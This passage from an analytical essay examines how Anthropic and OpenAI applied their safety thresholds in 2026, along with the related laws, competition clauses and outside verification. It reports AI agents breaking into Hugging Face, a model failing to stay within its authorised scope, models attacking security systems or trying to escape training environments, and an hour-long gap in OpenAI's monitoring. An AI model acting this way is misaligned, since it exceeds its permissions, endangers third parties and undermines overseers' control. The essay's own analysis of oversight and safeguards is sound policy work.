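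Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, answered with a list of sacrifices the company had made, including supporting California's AI law, delaying Mythos and refusing to sell to companies based in China. Both lists can be accurate, because a company can make such sacrifices and still decline to bind itself in advance.

### Anthropic crosses a threshold

One threshold in the rewritten policy concerns AI doubling the pace at which AI capabilities improve. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), Anthropic told American financial regulators on 10 November 2026 that it had met this threshold. The company based the decision on its overall rate of progress and its expectations for future models. A day earlier, in its safety report for a new model, Claude Mythos 5.2, it had judged that this model did not meet the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain".

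The two statements are compatible because one is about a single model and the other is about the company's research as a whole. But they leave it unclear which duties apply to which model. A threshold for self-improvement should specify whether it applies to a model or to a company.

Outside evidence supported the same conclusion. Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's AI capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Ajeya Cotra of METR took the findings to mean that Anthropic had already crossed its threshold.

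The estimate does not settle whether AI alone has doubled the pace of progress, because METR attributed only a majority of the acceleration to AI. If progress went from 1 unit a month to 2, and AI accounted for 60% of the increase, AI alone would have raised the pace to only 1.6 units. Anthropic also revised this threshold and the one for novel weapons before its August report, according to its *Risk Report* (2026). Such revisions can fix a bad definition, but they make it harder to hold a company to a threshold that its models are approaching.

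On 30 November, Amodei announced that Anthropic would delay the first stage of training for its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* reports that no specific incident prompted the delay and that Amodei presented it as holding the company to a higher standard. Anthropic would use the time to improve the model's alignment and the security of its weights, and would extend the delay if it was not satisfied by January.

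Anthropic also began waiting 14 days before using a significantly more capable model to improve future ones, and moved more than 100 employees to safety and security work, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Delays New AI Model Training To Boost Safety and Security*. The waiting period is voluntary, and Amodei wants a law to set it at 60 to 90 days.

### OpenAI reaches Critical

OpenAI's models moved through its thresholds in a little over a year.

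| Date | What happened |
|---|---|
| July 2025 | OpenAI treats a model as High in biology for the first time |
| February 2026 | It treats a model as High in cybersecurity for the first time |
| July 2026 | Its agents break into Hugging Face, and it begins pausing some work |
| 7 August | It cannot rule out that Astra is Critical in cybersecurity |
| 28 August | It restarts its largest reinforcement learning run |
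| 1 September | It rates Astra as Critical |
| 3 September | It releases Astra with limits on advanced cyber work |
| Late September | It shelves the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra |

Once a model reaches the Critical level, the framework requires OpenAI to halt further development until it has specified adequate safeguards and security controls. In 2025, OpenAI wrote that it expected to update the framework before any model reached that level. OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced on 7 August that Astra might already have reached it. On 18 August, OpenAI was still planning the update, according to its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026).

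OpenAI slowed development without halting it. Right after the break-in, it stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools that could reach the internet. It paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it intended to release and held back its largest planned run for longer. A significant number of other projects stayed on hold until they met new security rules, but some training and testing of Astra continued under those rules.

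It is debatable whether this met the framework's requirement. If the duty to halt began on 7 August, when OpenAI could no longer rule out the higher rating, the continued work on Astra is hard to justify unless adequate safeguards already existed on paper. If it began on 1 September, OpenAI had little left to halt, because it described the necessary safeguards in the same announcement as the rating. A company can in effect avoid a halt by preparing safeguards before it confirms the rating that requires one. This is reasonable if the safeguards are good, but a stricter framework would start the halt as soon as the company cannot rule out the higher rating.

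In response to the possible Critical rating, OpenAI applied its strictest security rules to Astra and began monitoring all use of the model with tools. It had previously required such monitoring only for training and evaluations. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computation being monitored, a significant increase for a company with limited chips.

OpenAI's monitoring is slower than a tripwire should be. The company aims to alert staff within 30 minutes of its system detecting suspicious activity. Staff are expected to pause the work if they cannot show within another 30 minutes that a serious alert is false. Over that combined hour, an agent that takes ten actions a second could take 36,000.

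The main restriction on the public was limited access to Astra's advanced cyber abilities, which OpenAI first opened to a small group of testers, with wider access for defenders to follow. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that the safeguards may also mistakenly stop ordinary users' legitimate tasks, even ones unrelated to cybersecurity. ChatGPT users may be able to review a flagged action, but a flagged task stops if another company's software is running it through OpenAI's service.

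OpenAI decided for itself that these safeguards were sufficient. In OpenAI's tests, Astra refused 91.5% of attempts to trick it into giving forbidden cyber help, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra also made no attempt to attack the surrounding security systems in a test based on the Hugging Face incident, while Sol tried in 56% of cases. But Astra completed unsanctioned attacks far more often than Sol in AISI's later simulations, an important risk that a release decision based only on OpenAI's tests would have missed.

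### The model that OpenAI held back

OpenAI's clearest act of restraint was to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a September Reuters report citing the Wall Street Journal. OpenAI sets its thresholds by what a model can do, but it held this model back because of how the model behaved. The tiers may have contributed indirectly, because a Critical model needs safeguards against its own unauthorised actions.

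OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) confirmed in November that the company had held the model back and had required a safety review before any move from research to internal use, or from internal use to release. OpenAI now writes safety cases, and it considers training frontier models without live internet access the responsible approach. Its strongest models also regularly try to break out of the training environment, which tests whether the isolation can withstand their abilities.

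These changes bring OpenAI closer to the proposals than its original thresholds did. Aguirre proposed safety cases, and *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures* proposed an air gap at its highest rating. OpenAI's version of the air gap applies mainly during training, when the company is least sure how a model will behave. As the model moves into use, OpenAI relaxes the isolation and relies more on alignment and monitoring.

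Holding back one version does not stop the line of models. By December AISI had already tested its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

### What the law requires

Company tiers are promises that the companies can rewrite, but the law has begun to make some of them binding. Anthropic notes that California, New York and the EU all call for frontier developers to publish frameworks for managing catastrophic risk. New York's law is not yet in force.

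California's law leaves developers to set their own thresholds, but the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million per violation if a large developer fails to follow its published framework or makes materially false statements about it. A voluntary tier therefore has some legal force for as long as the company keeps it, which gives the company a reason to promise less. The law also requires developers to report serious safety incidents.

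Calvin gives the example of Anthropic's "frontier compliance framework", a separate document written to go with its scaling policy. He considers it weaker than the policy and says it contains nothing binding on models used inside the company. If a regulator can enforce only this cautious legal document, outsiders have to trust Anthropic to follow the more ambitious policy.

The EU goes further for general-purpose models with systemic risk. Developers must test these models, reduce the risks they find, protect them from theft and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to demand information, evaluate a model itself and order a developer to restrict or withdraw it. It can also fine a developer up to 3% of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with revenue of €20 billion could owe €600 million, which is much harder to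 treat as a business expense than a $1 million fine.

Unlike these laws, Aguirre's scheme requires developers of the most dangerous permitted systems to get approval before training. California's law requires no approval at all, and the EU's lets developers train and release a model first, though the Commission can step in later. Neither law makes a pause automatic at any tier.

Trump and six technology companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence in September 2026. The accord is voluntary and has no penalty for a company that ignores it. According to *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), it advocates steps similar to Anthropic's use of embedded evaluators, who are outside experts with access like that of employees.

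### Restraint under competition

There is good evidence that tiers changed what companies did. They led Anthropic to build classifiers and OpenAI to monitor Astra more closely. There is much less evidence that tiers can make a company stop. At both companies, the strictest duty became less certain as it was about to apply. Anthropic removed its unconditional pledge to pause nine months before it crossed its research threshold, and OpenAI was revising its framework as its first model reached Critical.

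The timing also counts against the simplest version of this criticism, that companies only ever relax their rules. Anthropic announced the six-week delay after it had weakened its pledge, and OpenAI's pauses went beyond what its framework clearly required in July. The breaches of 2026 probably explain much of this. OpenAI cited both the Hugging Face incident and Astra's abilities as reasons for slowing down, and public pressure grew after each new case.

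Both companies address competitors in their rules. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) has an appendix on commitments related to competitors. OpenAI's framework lets it reduce its safeguards if a rival releases a High or Critical model without comparable protection. OpenAI must first confirm that this has happened. It must also judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, announce it publicly and stay more protective than the rival. The last condition keeps OpenAI from dropping to the level of the least careful company, but it still ties OpenAI's safeguards to that company's, so OpenAI can reduce them again if that company does.

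The case for such clauses is that restraint by one company achieves little when others carry on. Suppose, using invented numbers, that two companies each have a 2% annual chance of causing a disaster, or about 4% together. If one halves its own risk, the total falls to about 3%. If customers then move to the less careful rival and raise its risk to 2.5%, the total is still about 3.5%. Restraint is pointless only if it raises the rival's risk by as much as it reduces the careful company's own. That might happen if the careful company stopped for years, but it is much less likely with a six-week delay.

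By Amodei's account, American AI companies are usually within a few months of one another, and their lead over Chinese models seldom exceeds six to twelve months, so even a six-week delay would use up half of a three-month lead. But WPXI reports that Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay, less than two weeks after their stock market debut. One day's trading can have many causes, so this is only weak evidence that restraint harms companies less than they fear.

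Amodei argues that competition can also improve safety. He asks recruits to tell the companies they turned down which responsible practice drew them to Anthropic, and he finds that those companies then take more interest in it. He admits that this "race to the top" works best for the leading company and that staying in the lead speeds up the whole field. Zvi replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this trade-off is bad if even the best company's safeguards are inadequate, because the others copy its speed as well as its safety practices.

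The spread of frameworks after 2023 supports Amodei's view that rivals would copy Anthropic's approach. It supports him less on pauses, because developers give up more by pausing than by copying documents or classifiers. His proposals now reflect this. He considers stopping AI development infeasible and undesirable, but wants the law to block models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the if-then rule that Anthropic would no longer follow alone, except that every developer would have to follow it.

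OpenAI took a similar position on the same day. Its *People must remain in control of the future* proposes a starting point for shared safety standards and accepts limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Critics of Amodei's plan worry that such rules could restrict competition and give established companies more influence over the standards. That concern is fair when those companies help write the thresholds, and it is a reason to have an independent body set them.

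### Which duties an outsider could check

A shared rule would still work only if someone could check whether a company had obeyed it, and some duties are much easier for an outsider to check than others.

| Duty | What an outsider could check | What remains uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Publish a framework or risk report | The document itself | Whether it is accurate and complete |
| Restrict dangerous functions | Whether the public version refuses dangerous requests | What vetted customers and staff can do |
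| Rate hacking ability correctly | Results from independent tests | Whether the testers drew out the model's full ability |
| Rate automated research correctly | Company records, with confidential access | How much of any acceleration came from AI |
| Pause training | Computing logs, with inside access | Whether the work moved to another project |
| Have sufficient safeguards | Attempts to break them | Whether a better attacker would succeed |

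Pausing is one of the most important duties, but the public has almost no way to check whether a developer has paused. OpenAI disclosed its two-week pause only after it had ended. An inspector with access to the computing logs could have confirmed the pause while it was happening.

Embedded evaluators could fill part of this gap. Six of Anthropic's embedded evaluators will come from METR, according to Punto Informatico's *Anthropic sceglie METR per la valutazione dei modelli Claude*. The evaluators may not own shares in the company or receive funding from it. They will not see user data, legal material or details of the models' design. Anthropic cannot forbid METR from publishing its analysis, but it can ask METR to remove information that falls into a few predefined categories.

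METR's earlier assessment of Anthropic's research shows why the limits on redaction matter. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, accepted that the company's redactions made METR's work harder for others to check. Scrutiny and secrecy conflict for a self-improvement tier, because the best evidence that a company has crossed the threshold may also show others how to cross it. A government inspector with a duty of secrecy could examine such evidence without publishing it and act on the findings.
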